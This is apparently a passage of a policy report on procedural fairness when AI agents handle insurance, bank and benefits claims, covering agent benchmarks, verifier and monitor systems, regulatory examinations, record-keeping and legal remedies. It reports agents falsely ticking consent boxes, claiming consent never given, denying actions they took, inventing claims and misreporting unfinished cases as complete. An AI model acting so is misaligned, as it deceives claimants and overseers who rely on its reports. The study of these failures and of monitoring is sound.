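Each model attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. The agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those (28%). Claude Opus 5 had the highest outcome rate, 81.6%, but met all four conditions in only 52.5% of its runs.

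How much a test checks evidently has a large effect on the share of false-passes, so the fall from 80% to 28% does not show that models have improved. Vasudevan and colleagues left 134 rules of conduct out of the grade because checking them requires judgment about what the agent wrote, while CXBench uses an AI judge to assess rules of that kind. If we count only the failures that CXBench's fixed rules detected, 137 of its 582 outcome passes (24%) were false-passes. The two tests' tasks are too different for a close comparison.

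#### Consent that the patient never gave

Most of the permission failures in BABA-Bench involved consent. In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid programme. Claude Opus 5 asked whether it could contact his primary care office and sign a consent form for that office, and he agreed. The form had a box confirming that he had reviewed when the permission would end and how to revoke it. The agent ticked the box without asking him. It later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and member number, and claimed he had consented to this, although his consent covered only the primary care office.

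Sixteen runs by various models reached every required outcome in this case, and in all sixteen the model made the same false statement on the form. Someone who checked the finished file would see a completed consent form and a successful request.

Successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the agents don't seem to have been taking shortcuts. Ignorance of the rules doesn't fully explain the violations either. Agents read the available guide to obtaining consent in 76% of runs. On average within each model, permission failures occurred in 29% of runs in which the agent read the guide and 39% of runs in which it didn't.

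When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced how much Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 reasoned before acting, its outcome rate fell by 8.5 percentage points, but the share of runs that met all four conditions fell by 27 points. A company that reduced reasoning to save money and monitored only outcomes would miss most of this decline. Another experiment showed that the models could usually follow a proper procedure but often failed to work one out for themselves. When the researchers gave the agent a complete, valid route through each case, Muse Spark's pass rate rose from 44.0% to 97.2%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 29.8% to 91.5%.

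### Whether a reviewer can see the failure

Once an agent is in use, a company has no prepared answer to compare each case with, so it might have a second language model read the customer's request and the agent's final reply and decide whether the agent handled the case well. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge* on a simulated refund desk.

A script that always followed the procedure handled 100 requests. It verified the customer, looked up the order, read the policy, checked eligibility, refunded the authorised amount or passed the case to a person, and replied. Software then made 300 faulty runs by inserting a single fault into each copy of such a run, with 50 runs for each of six kinds of fault. Four kinds, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding an unauthorised amount, left the final reply unchanged.

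A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four kinds. That looks like partial success, but it flagged the corresponding faultless runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends a different measure:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their faultless twins flagged

The result was zero for all four kinds of fault, which was almost certain because the judge received identical text for both twins. A company that counted only the faults its reviewer flagged could have thought it was catching as many as three-quarters of the faults.

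The same model did much better when it saw the whole trace and was told to check each step, flagging all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 faultless runs. But with so few faultless runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's real cases contained a fault, only about 55% of the model's flags would be right. As with fraud detection, even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags when most cases have no fault.

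The step-checking judge usually missed false claims in the agent's reply. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added one of four invented statements, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", when there was no sign of any subscription. The judge caught one of the four in all eight runs that contained it, but caught the other three in only one run out of 42. Misstatements of this kind can be expensive, as one was for Air Canada, so a company should check the reply against the records separately.

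Mohammadi used two small models that run on an ordinary workstation, and stronger models would probably do better. But the faults were also simpler than real ones. When a language model replaced the script that ran the refund desk, a rule-based program found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and the step-checking judge flagged only six of those 13.

### Checking each action before it happens

A review afterwards can find a wrongful refund but can't prevent it. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, put a second model, the verifier, between the agent and the company's systems:

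1. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into a checklist for each action that changes a record, such as cancelling a booking.
2. When the agent tries to take such an action, the software holds it. Simple lookups go straight through.
3. The verifier reads the policy, the checklist and the whole conversation, and marks each requirement as met or not met. It has instructions to trust facts that a lookup has confirmed, not the customer's word.
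4. If the action complies, the software carries it out. If not, the software blocks it and sends the agent a short message explaining what is missing, for example that the customer hasn't yet confirmed the price.
5. The agent can then complete the missing step and try again.

The verifier needs the conversation to judge whether an action is right. For example, a command to book a flight looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from one version of the verifier, the agent failed all 104 runs in which it should have changed a booking. When the verifier could see the conversation, the agent succeeded in 26% of those runs.

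On the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, another benchmark in the τ-bench family, the verifier raised the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts. This share rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The verifier also reduced the share of record changes that Sonnet made without first doing a required lookup, from 14.7% to 4.2%. For GPT-5.4, that share fell only from 33.8% to 29.1%.

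The extra model calls cost roughly one cent per conversation and added an average of 13 to 45 seconds, depending on the model. In one case, the verifier wrongly allowed a payment because the agent had said a gift card held enough money, although no lookup had confirmed it. The airline's simulated system then rejected the payment. In another case, the verifier wrongly blocked a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of the single word "yes".

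The gains were also one-sided. GPT-5.4 improved only on tasks where it should have refused, from 75% to 100%, and stayed at 19% on tasks where it should have acted. For someone with a valid claim, the more serious problem is that the verifier may never check a wrongful refusal. The software calls the verifier only when the agent tries to change a record, and an agent may refuse a claim without changing one. An agency could fix this by requiring the agent to submit each refusal as a formal action with its own checklist of evidence, reasons and appeal rights. Promises can also go unchecked, since an agent can tell a customer that a refund is coming without trying to issue one.

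### Guiding the agent through the steps

Some procedures consist mostly of steps that change no record. For instance, a telephone company's agent may have to find out why a customer's phone has no signal, tell the customer which setting to change, and ask whether that worked. A system that checks only changes to records would rarely intervene in such procedures.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the policy an agent must follow into a workflow graph, which shows the required steps and the branches between them. After each customer message, a verifier moves forward through the graph past every step that the conversation or a lookup shows to be complete. It stops at the first incomplete step and tells the agent what to do next before the agent replies. The software stores the current position in the graph, so neither the verifier nor the agent has to keep track of it.

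The table shows how GPT-5.4 performed with each system. The first three rows give the share of τ²-bench tasks on which it succeeded in all four attempts.

| | No extra system | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Online shop | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telephone company | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Telephone company: runs with the right result and every required step | 17.5% | 13.1% | 56.2% |

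Across the three businesses, the pass rate averaged 42% without any extra system and 62% with PolicyGuide. Nearly all the difference between the two systems comes from the telephone company, where Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the policy's requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the airline and shop policies.

The measure in the last row is the most relevant to procedural fairness because it requires the right process as well as the right outcome. To assess this, two of the authors wrote out the required steps for 40 telephone tasks and checked all 160 runs. PolicyGuard did no better on this measure than the agent alone. Small errors also added up. In runs where the unaided agent reached the right outcome, it completed 86% of the required steps, but it got every step right in only 35% of those runs.

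Giving the agent the map without the verifier worked much less well. It helped slightly on the airline and telephone company tasks, but on a set of 40 shop tasks the pass rate fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. The written route in BABA-Bench helped a great deal, but it was a finished plan for one case. The map covers every kind of request, so the agent still has to work out which part applies.

PolicyGuide costs between 34 and 56 cents per conversation, much more than PolicyGuard. It also makes the conversation take about five and a half times as long, typically more than three minutes instead of less than one. Each check takes around 20 seconds. A bank could easily justify 56 cents for a $480 dispute, but many customers would find the pauses annoying. An agency handling written applications could ignore the delay.

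The system also does not force the agent to comply. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software blocks the change once and sends a correction. If the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. This keeps the two models from getting stuck in a loop, but it would be unsuitable where the change stops someone's benefits. Even with guidance, 44% of the telephone runs had a wrong result or a missing step.

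### How the surrounding software changes compliance

PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide improve an agent without changing its model. An agent can also get worse with the same model, if a company tests the model in one set-up and deploys it in another. In *The Harness Is the Model*, published in November, Huyut (2026) measured how much the set-up matters at a simulated bank. A harness is the software around a model that determines what information the model sees, what tools it can use and whether anything checks its actions.

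The bank's manual had 40 sections, many of them based on EU rules about credit, payments, investments, data protection and money laundering. Four openly available models handled 156 cases each in five harnesses:

- a fixed pipeline that made the lookups first and then asked the model for one decision;
- a loop in which the model chose each lookup and action itself;
- the same loop, but with the manual available only through a search tool;
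- the loop with a long history of harmless past dealings with the customer added;
- the loop with a reviewer, a second copy of the same model that could block any action or message.

A program scored all 3,120 runs from the actions the agents took and the messages they sent, counting forbidden conduct and wrongful refusals separately.

Averaged over the four models, accuracy varied little between harnesses, from 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 82.1% when it had to search for the manual, the lowest of the four models, and 93.6% with the reviewer, the highest. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the harness made no detectable difference. The evidence that the harness affects some models more than others falls just short of the usual statistical standard, so the exact rankings shouldn't carry much weight. Still, a bank would be unwise to assume that a model's test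 score will hold if the model receives the rules in a different way.

The reviewer was the most useful addition. It cut the share of cases with forbidden conduct from 9.6% to 6.4%, and wrongful refusals did not increase. It couldn't help with everything, though. Customers had 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement, and in every harness the agents got between 67% and 71% of the withdrawal cases right. The reviewer made no difference to these, presumably because it miscounted the days in the same way. An ordinary program can count days perfectly, so companies should leave deadlines to one. (The models were of moderate size and ran with their reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may make this mistake less often.)

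DeepSeek-V4-Flash appears in both this study and CXBench. It passed both verdicts in 13.3% of its CXBench runs but handled 84.6% to 92.9% of Huyut's cases correctly. The bank's manual stated its rules explicitly, and the program checked for particular forbidden or missing actions rather than a full checklist of good practice. Both figures are correct, but a vendor could quote either as the model's "compliance rate".

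#### When the message contradicts the action

In 26% of the 287 runs with forbidden conduct, the agent denied to the customer that it had taken an action it had just taken. Typically, a customer asked to withdraw from a loan after the deadline, and the agent processed the withdrawal. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the withdrawal period had expired and it couldn't process the request.

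The problem was most common in the pipeline, where the model wrote its list of actions before its message. In several runs, the model noticed while writing the message that it had miscounted the days, but the withdrawal was already on the list.

Under EU law, a borrower who withdraws from a credit agreement must repay the loan within 30 days, so this customer might owe the whole sum without knowing it. A regulator sampling the bank's correspondence would see a polite and correct refusal.

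The 26% figure is approximate. Two AI judges had to agree on each case, and their labels matched Huyut's well in a blind check of 100 runs. But the customer's second message followed a script that assumed the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the false denials.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of reporting unfinished cases as complete. In BABA-Bench, 233 (32%) of the 717 final reports that clearly claimed the case was complete came from runs in which the agent had not reached every required outcome. A company therefore has to check an agent's account against the record of its actions, whether or not the agent says the case is complete.

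### What the tests leave out

CXBench bases the expected result on the simulated customer's private facts. If those facts include a cash machine that paid out $60 instead of $100, the right outcome is a dispute for the difference, with no check on whether the customer miscounted. Real claims often depend on that kind of question. Helen Brandt's insurer had to find out how long a pipe had been leaking, which she may not have known.

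Models are weaker at establishing the facts of a claim. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 car, property and health insurance cases based on real claim materials. Every model did worst at deciding what had happened and what had caused it, with accuracy between 70% and 76%. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) studies benefits claims in which the evidence is insufficient and the proper response is to ask for more. According to the paper, most tests leave out such claims. An agent might therefore give every notice and follow every step in order, yet still conclude that a worker resigned when her employer had in fact dismissed her.

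Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real claimants. They know their own facts and answer the question, while real claimants may be ill, frightened or unable to read well, and some give up halfway through. A process check can confirm that the agent sent a notice, but not that the person understood it. In Idaho, most of one service coordinator's clients could not read their notices, so an agent could have scored perfectly on this step without informing most of them.

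CXBench mostly tests requests that the customer wants to go through, such as filing a dispute or arranging a payment, but procedural fairness matters most when a request is refused. The airline and bank tests include requests that the agent should refuse, but they score only whether it refused, not whether it gave accurate reasons or explained how to appeal. A useful test for a benefits agency would include many justified and unjustified refusals and have experienced appeal lawyers grade the refusal letters.

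Perhaps the most important omission is a comparison with people. Vasudevan and colleagues have no results for human advocates, and CXBench scores only models. The Federal Reserve examiner's review found that bank staff also skip required steps, and a tired employee might fail a 20-item checklist most of the time. Without that comparison, the tests can show that agents often break procedure, but not whether claimants would be better off with a person. A company that records its customer calls could make the comparison fairly cheaply by grading a sample of its employees' cases against the same checklist it uses for the agent.

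## Records, examinations and audits

Tests of AI agents use invented customers and cases with known answers, but a regulator examining how an insurer treated real people has only the files the insurer kept. CXBench could detect a missing notice because its software recorded every message. If an insurer keeps no such record, nobody can later tell whether the agent gave the notice.

In the United States, state insurance departments inspect these files in market conduct examinations. Some examinations cover most of an insurer's business, while others target a problem that complaints have revealed. Examiners work from the NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook*. The Washington Administrative Code's *Procedures manuals* adopts the handbook for all of Washington State's market conduct oversight.

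### How an examiner tests a process

Suppose that an examiner is looking into Helen Brandt's insurer. She would work roughly like this:

1. Population. She asks for a data file listing every home insurance claim that the insurer refused last year. The handbook has examiners request paid and unpaid claims separately. If she mixed them and the insurer refused 10% of claims, a sample of 100 would contain only about ten refusals.
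2. Sample. She picks 100 of the refusals at random, so that the insurer can't choose which ones she sees.
3. Reconstruction. She opens each file and works out who did what, when, and on what evidence. Several states require this to be possible. In California, for instance, a claim file must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the important events and their dates.
4. Comparison. She checks the file against each duty in turn, such as investigating the loss, naming the policy provision and replying in time. Brandt's file would fail several of these checks even though the refusal was correct.

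Examiners can easily start with an incomplete list of claims, because a claim that software left in a queue is neither paid nor refused, and a customer whom a chatbot discouraged from claiming isn't listed at all. Under the handbook, examiners normally compare the insurer's data with the state figures in its financial statements, but those figures are usually unaudited, so the comparison can be inconclusive. If the insurer uses an AI agent, the examiner should also ask for a list of its conversations and look for customers who described a loss but never got a claim number.

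### What a sample of 100 files can show

The handbook has long set an error tolerance of 7% for claims and 10% for most other work. In Missouri, examiners presume that an insurer above the tolerance has a general business practice of breaking the rule. The presumption matters because many state claims laws penalise an insurer only for a general practice or a flagrant violation.

With 100 files, the insurer passes if the examiner finds seven errors or fewer. If p is the share of all the insurer's files that contain an error, then

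chance of passing = sum, for k from 0 to 7, of C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from 100.

| Files with an error | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 13% |
| 6% | 75% | 25% |
| 8% | 45% | 55% |
| 10% | 21% | 79% |
| 12% | 8% | 92% |
| 15% | 1% | 99% |

If an examiner reads 100 refusal files and allows an error rate of up to 7%, an insurer that mishandles 10% of its refusals has about a one in five chance of passing, while one that mishandles 6% has a one in four chance of failing. If the examiner reads 400 files and keeps the same limit, the first insurer's chance of passing drops to about 2%. But an insurer with an 8% error rate would still pass about a quarter of the time, and the examination would take four times as long.

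Testing several duties raises the chance that an insurer will fail at least one. If an insurer has a 5% error rate on each of ten duties, and the errors are independent, it has about a 75% chance of exceeding the tolerance on at least one. An examiner who reports only the worst result will make a fairly careful insurer look bad.

In Carlton Fields' *A New Playbook for Market Conduct*, insurers also object that examiners don't keep to the handbook's benchmark, and several want examinations to focus on conduct that puts consumers at risk. Their objection has some merit, since a letter sent one day late and a refusal without any investigation can each count as one error. But if a file doesn't mention the customer's response, an examiner can't tell from it how much harm a missing notice did. According to the insurers' association NAMIC, the NAIC has been reviewing market conduct regulation, including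 the handbook, and planned to consider recommendations at its autumn 2026 meeting.

#### Why software errors need a different approach

An error tolerance makes sense for human adjusters, who all forget things occasionally, but software repeats a mistake in every similar case. If a fault affects one claim in 200 at an insurer that handles a million claims a year, it harms 5,000 people, yet a random sample of 100 claims has a 61% chance of missing it. Even if the sample includes one of these claims, the insurer is still well within the tolerance.

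An examiner who finds even one software error should ask what caused it and have the insurer search for every claim the software processed the same way. Under Washington's new claims rules, an insurer could stay within the handbook's tolerance and still be held responsible for each mishandled file.

The handbook also allows examiners to test every record, rather than a sample, when the information is in a structured field. For example, an examiner can check whether everyone who received a commission had a licence. She could similarly check whether each refusal letter went out on time, or whether the insurer refused any water claims without recording an inspection.

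Under the handbook, examiners read adjusters' notes during the examination instead of requesting them as data, because the notes are long and written as free text. AI agents also leave mostly free text, and far more of it. An insurer could help examiners by having its software record the main facts, such as the ground for refusal, the document that supports it and the date of the notice, in fixed fields. Examiners could also use a language model to read the rest, provided they checked a sample of its findings by hand.

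### The NAIC's bulletin and evaluation tool

File reviews reveal errors but often not their causes. The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, therefore deals with how insurers manage their systems. It calls for a written programme covering governance, risk controls, internal audit and outside vendors. The draft bulletin encouraged insurers to get board approval for this programme, according to Insurance Journal's *NAIC Releases Highly Anticipated Draft Model Bulletin on Insurers’ AI Use* (2023). The final version gives responsibility to senior managers who answer to the board.

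The bulletin also warns insurers that regulators may ask for records about their vendors. JD Supra's *NAIC releases highly-anticipated draft model bulletin on artificial intelligence systems* (2023) noted that under the draft, vendors might have to accept inspection by 50 state insurance departments. This would be a real burden for a small vendor, but if regulators could not see vendors' records, an insurer could avoid scrutiny by buying its software instead of building it.

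The NAIC then drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, since renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to give examiners a common set of questions. Version 5.0 appears in the meeting papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) and has four parts.

| Part | What the insurer must describe |
|---|---|
| Exhibit A | How many AI systems it uses in each area, such as claims or fraud; how many models directly affect consumers; a list of models with its own risk rating for each |
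| Exhibit B | Its AI programme, including who runs it, how staff test systems and vendors, how they find errors and track complaints, and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced a system |
| Exhibit C | Each high-risk model's version, purpose, limitations and last test, how the insurer checks it against claims law, and any action regulators have taken over it |
| Exhibit D | The data behind its models, from weather and aerial images to criminal convictions, social media and voice analysis |

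The answers should help an examiner decide where to look. If she learns that a fraud model chooses which claims to hold for investigation, she can draw a sample from those claims. But the questions cover systems and policies, and none requires a sample of individual decisions. An insurer whose policy requires a doctor to read every file could supply that policy even if its doctors sign refusals in batches.

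The definitions leave some gaps too. Insurers set their own criteria for high risk, so a claims model that an insurer rates as moderate risk may never appear in Exhibit C unless the regulator asks for it. A system has "direct consumer impact" only if it automates a decision or suggests an answer to the person deciding. An insurer could say that a program that summarises claims for adjusters does neither, even though an adjuster who reads only the summary will not consider anything the program left out.

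In August, the working group heard from Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength. He said that an insurer should be able to show an example of a person challenging a system's result, changing it or stopping the process. For AI agents, he wanted evidence that the insurer had tested their permissions, had logged their actions well enough to reconstruct them, and could stop an agent and undo its work. When he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. Most of this comes in conversation, and he has seen little documentation. He also said that insurers mostly use agents in early pilots and lower-stakes roles, which gives regulators some time to decide what records they want before agents handle many claims.

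#### The pilot and the industry's objections

Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues report in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* that the NAIC first planned a smaller pilot and later added states, the last of them California. The twelve states began the pilot in March 2026. Some used the evaluation tool in examinations already planned, and others sent it out as a separate questionnaire. The pilot was due to end in September, but the NAIC warned that some states might need longer, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC broadened the pilot's scope amid concerns about AI from within the AI industry.

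Before the pilot began, eight insurance trade groups objected in a joint letter (Joint Trades, 2025) that participation was optional for states but mandatory for insurers, and that regulators could apparently punish an insurer for what it disclosed. The groups wanted voluntary participation and a promise to use the answers only to improve the tool.

The complaint about punishment is partly fair, since an insurer that expects a fine for a frank answer will give a guarded one. But a regulator who learns that an insurer is wrongly refusing claims can't reasonably ignore it just because the question was part of a trial of the tool. Voluntary participation would also tend to attract insurers with good controls, so the NAIC would learn little about how the tool works on the others.

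Other objections concerned particular questions. One commenter, in a letter collected by the NAIC, wanted all of Exhibit D removed because completing it by hand would be too burdensome. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents many health insurers, feared that some answers would breach confidentiality agreements with AI vendors, according to Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States*. Exhibit D remains in version 5.0, but regulators can shorten any part to suit a limited examination, and they may accept answers the insurer has already given another state. The NAIC also added a statement that its questions about AI programmes create no new requirements.

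The working group planned to consider adopting version 7.0 of the tool in November 2026, after two more rounds of comment. It is not yet clear whether it did. Adoption wouldn't oblige any state to use the tool, since regulators have treated it as optional from the start, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). Connecticut, one of the pilot states, may make ongoing testing compulsory through the rules it proposed in December.

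### Maryland's reports and the record of penalties

Maryland collects figures on refusals without waiting for an examination. Health insurers send the state quarterly reports on the care they refused. Since October 2025, they have also had to report whether they used AI, an algorithm or other software to make those decisions. Under another 2025 law, an insurer must explain the increase if its refusals for one type of service rise by 10% in a year or 25% over three years.

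A sudden rise in refusals is a good reason to open an examination, because a new program or a changed threshold can double them overnight. The question about software may prove less useful, because almost every refusal now passes through some program and most insurers could truthfully answer yes for nearly all of them. The state would learn more if insurers also reported, for each system, how often reviewers rejected the software's recommendation and how often patients won on appeal. As with overturn rates, the state would need to check a random sample of refusals to interpret these figures.

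The best-known penalty over automated claims handling dates from 2010, when Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle a multistate examination of its use of Colossus, a program that helped adjusters value injury claims. Regulators had criticised how the company managed settings that affected the program's valuations. Allstate also agreed to oversee those settings more closely and to tell claimants that it might use such software.

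There seems to be no comparable public fine or order against an insurer for using a predictive model or AI agent to handle claims. This is only weak evidence that insurers are complying. Examinations can take years, much of the material stays confidential, and a regulator who fines an insurer for refusing claims without investigation may never mention the software that made skipping investigations routine.

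### Standards for government agencies

Benefits agencies don't face market conduct examinations, but an ombudsman may investigate them, as in Australia. Some governments have set standards that agencies must meet before and after they automate a decision.

| | Canada | New Zealand | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 | The Ministry of Social Development's Automated Decision-Making Standard | A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 on "high-impact" AI |
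| Scope | Federal systems that make or support administrative decisions | Automated decisions by the ministry, which pays benefits | Federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects |
| Before use | A scored impact assessment, which the department must publish | An assessment of privacy, human rights and ethics | Testing and an impact assessment |
| Human role | A person makes the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels | The process for challenging a decision can't itself be automated | Human oversight, and a way to appeal where appropriate |

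Canada's directive is the most helpful for reconstructing a past decision. It requires departments to document the decisions their systems make. If they use proprietary software, they must keep every released version and retain the right to inspect and test the software.

The American memorandum allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a requirement, for example when it would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies. States run Medicaid, unemployment insurance and SNAP, so it does not cover most of the American benefits decisions described so far.

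Evidence that agencies follow these standards is limited. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canada's government. By then, departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. The gap exaggerates non-compliance, because many of the tools don't make decisions about people, and the directive didn't cover systems from before April 2020. But an outsider can't easily tell which missing assessments the directive required.

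Federal agencies in the United States must publish yearly inventories of their AI. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. Agencies had until April 2026 to put in place the safeguards for high-impact AI. An agency is unlikely to have assessed a system it didn't list, so an auditor should begin by comparing the inventory with the agency's software contracts.

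In New Zealand, the ministry applies its own standard to itself, and there is little public evidence of how well it does so. In 2021, the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed a related charter on algorithms, which the ministry and other agencies had signed. It found wide support for the charter, but also found that large agencies had difficulty identifying all the algorithms they used.

Even a complete set of assessments would describe only how each system should work. Australia unlawfully cancelled benefits because its software no longer matched the law after Parliament changed it. Anyone who assessed the software before the change would have found nothing wrong. Auditors therefore also have to check recent decisions, and they need records to do so.

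### What an agent's record must contain

An examiner can reconstruct a human adjuster's decision from letters, notes and the adjuster's memory of the case. Asking an AI agent what it remembers isn't useful, so the record has to contain everything that could have affected the decision.

| Part of the record | What to keep | What an examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The exact model, its settings and instructions, the tools it could use, and the legal or policy rules in force that day | Which other cases a fault could have affected |
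| Evidence | A copy of each document and database entry as the agent received it, with its source and time | Whether the facts supported the decision |
| Actions | Every message, lookup and attempted action in order, including those that failed or that other software blocked | Whether the agent took the required steps before deciding |
| Review | Who reviewed the case, what they saw and opened, for how long, and what they changed | Whether a person really decided |
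| Notice | The exact letter, when the organisation sent it and by what route | Whether the claimant got the true reasons in time to appeal |

A link to a property database is not adequate evidence, because the entry may have changed by the time anyone checks it. Recording only the model's name is also inadequate because, as Imsirovic pointed out, a vendor's update can change how a system behaves when the insurer has changed nothing. He also described tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks with ten times the computing budget and no retraining. A claims agent may also behave differently when its owner changes its computing budget, so the record should include that budget.

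Failed lookups matter because they show what the agent didn't know. Suppose that Brandt's insurer had used an agent, and that the agent closed her case with this summary: "Reviewed the policy and the plumber's report. Confirmed that the leak lasted more than fourteen days." The log might read:

- 10:02:11. Opened the claim form.
- 10:02:14. Opened the policy at Exclusion 7.
- 10:02:15. Requested the plumber's report. The system returned an error.
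- 10:02:19. Looked up the age of the house.
- 10:02:31. Recommended refusal.

The summary is clear, and its conclusion about the leak happens to be true, but only the log shows that the agent never read the report. If the insurer kept just the summary, an examiner would record that the investigation was proper and pass the file.

The earlier experiments with hints and bank customers showed that a model's account of its own work can be false. A second model that writes the summary from the full log should do better, since the log includes the failed lookup, but it may still leave the lookup out. Summaries make a long file easier to navigate, so an examiner can start with the summary and check it against the log. Any mismatch is worth reporting, even if the decision was right.

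The software surrounding an agent should write the log, and the agent should be unable to change it. At the NAIC meeting in August, the Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov described a hypothetical agent that permanently deletes an insurer's claims data to free up storage. An insurer could protect itself by keeping a second copy of its logs on a system that the agent can't reach.

Even a complete log doesn't show why the model recommended refusal. The rerun test described earlier can help, but only if the auditor can use the same version of the model. Vendors regularly withdraw old versions, so an organisation that rents its model should negotiate for continued access or run the test on a sample of cases while the version is still available.

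Organisations also have to decide how long to keep these records. Under the EU's AI Act, those who use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is too short for many disputes. Members of American employer health plans have about six months just to begin an appeal, and a lawsuit or an examination may come years later. But the logs will contain medical records, bank statements and whatever else claimants sent, so keeping them forever would create a serious privacy risk. It would be sensible to keep them until nobody can still appeal, sue over or examine the decision, and to limit access to people who need to check it.

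## Remedies when the procedure was wrong, even if the result was right

Helen Brandt's insurer owed her nothing for her kitchen floor, because the pipe had leaked for two months, but it handled her claim badly at every step. If she learned all this from the insurer's records and went to court, she would have no good argument for the $6,000. Any other remedy would depend on whether a public body or a private company refused her claim, where she lives and, in the United States, whether her insurance came through an employer.

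### One dollar under the US Constitution

If an American public agency had refused her, she would have to rely on *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case about two Chicago schoolboys. A principal saw Jarius Piphus sharing what looked and smelled like a marijuana cigarette. Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader, wore an earring, breaking a rule against gang symbols. Their schools suspended each boy for 20 days without a hearing. Officials met Piphus and his mother, but only to explain the suspension, not to find out whether he had been smoking.

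An appeals court held that the boys should receive substantial damages even if they deserved their suspensions. Justice Powell, who had also written *Mathews v. Eldridge*, disagreed. He reasoned that a hearing exists to prevent mistaken suspensions, so if the schools would have suspended the boys after a proper hearing, the lack of one had not caused them to miss any school. In that case they could recover nominal damages "not to exceed one dollar".

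The boys argued that unfair treatment always causes distress, so courts should presume it, as they do in some defamation cases. Powell replied that some people feel no distress over a defective procedure, and may not know about the defect until they consult a lawyer. Others are upset about the suspension itself, which they would have received anyway. A claimant can recover for distress only by proving that the unfair procedure caused it.

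An award of one dollar establishes that officials violated the Constitution, but it hardly deters them from doing so again. Justice Powell expected legal fees to be a stronger deterrent, since officials who lose may have to pay the other side's lawyers. The Court weakened that deterrent in *Farrar v. Hobby* (1992), when it held that a plaintiff who wins only nominal damages because he can't prove a loss should usually get no fees.

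Someone losing a continuing benefit can gain much more from a court order than from damages. In Idaho, a court order restored people's old care budgets until the state gave proper notice. It covered everyone affected, including any whose cuts were correct.

### The English test

English courts generally award no damages for an unfair procedure alone, but they can cancel a decision and make the authority decide again. Under the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, the High Court must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error. The court can disregard this rule only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

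*Making a difference* (Green and Rowlands, 2026) sets out how this changed the older rule. Judges used to have a choice about refusing a remedy if the correct procedure would inevitably have led to the same outcome. They now have a duty to refuse one if a similar, though not necessarily identical, outcome was highly likely.

In *BUJ v Bromley* (2026), a London council closed an adult education centre without consulting the people who used it. The judge held that fairness required a consultation and that the learners had something relevant to say. But the council had fully explained its budget and housing needs, and the judge concluded that nothing the learners could have said would have changed the result. The court therefore let the closure stand.

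It is difficult for a judge to predict the effect of arguments that the decision-maker never heard. Justice Megarry warned in *John v Rees* (1970) that the law is full of open-and-shut cases that turned out not to be. The Court of Appeal insisted on better evidence in *Hippolyte* (2025). The Home Secretary had refused a St Lucian woman permission to stay in Britain because she had not lived there continuously, without considering whether to make an exception. The first judge thought that the Home Secretary would very probably have refused anyway. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different* (2026), the Court of Appeal reversed this because the government had given no evidence of what it would have done, so the judge had in effect made the decision himself. Hippolyte won only the right to a new decision, but Jackson, in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior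 Courts Act*, describes the case as the first in which an appeal court reversed a refusal of relief under this test.

An agency that uses software to apply a fixed income limit could easily meet the test. If it forgot to send a notice, it could repeat the calculation and show that the refusal would stand. An agency would struggle where the law requires an official to weigh someone's circumstances, as with the 964 benefit cancellations in Australia, because nobody knows what the official would have decided. Running an AI agent on the same file 100 times and showing that it always refuses the claim would be poor evidence if the claimant complains that nobody heard her, since the file doesn't contain what she would have said.

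The test matters less for most British benefits, because claimants can appeal to a tribunal that decides the claim afresh.

### The Australian test

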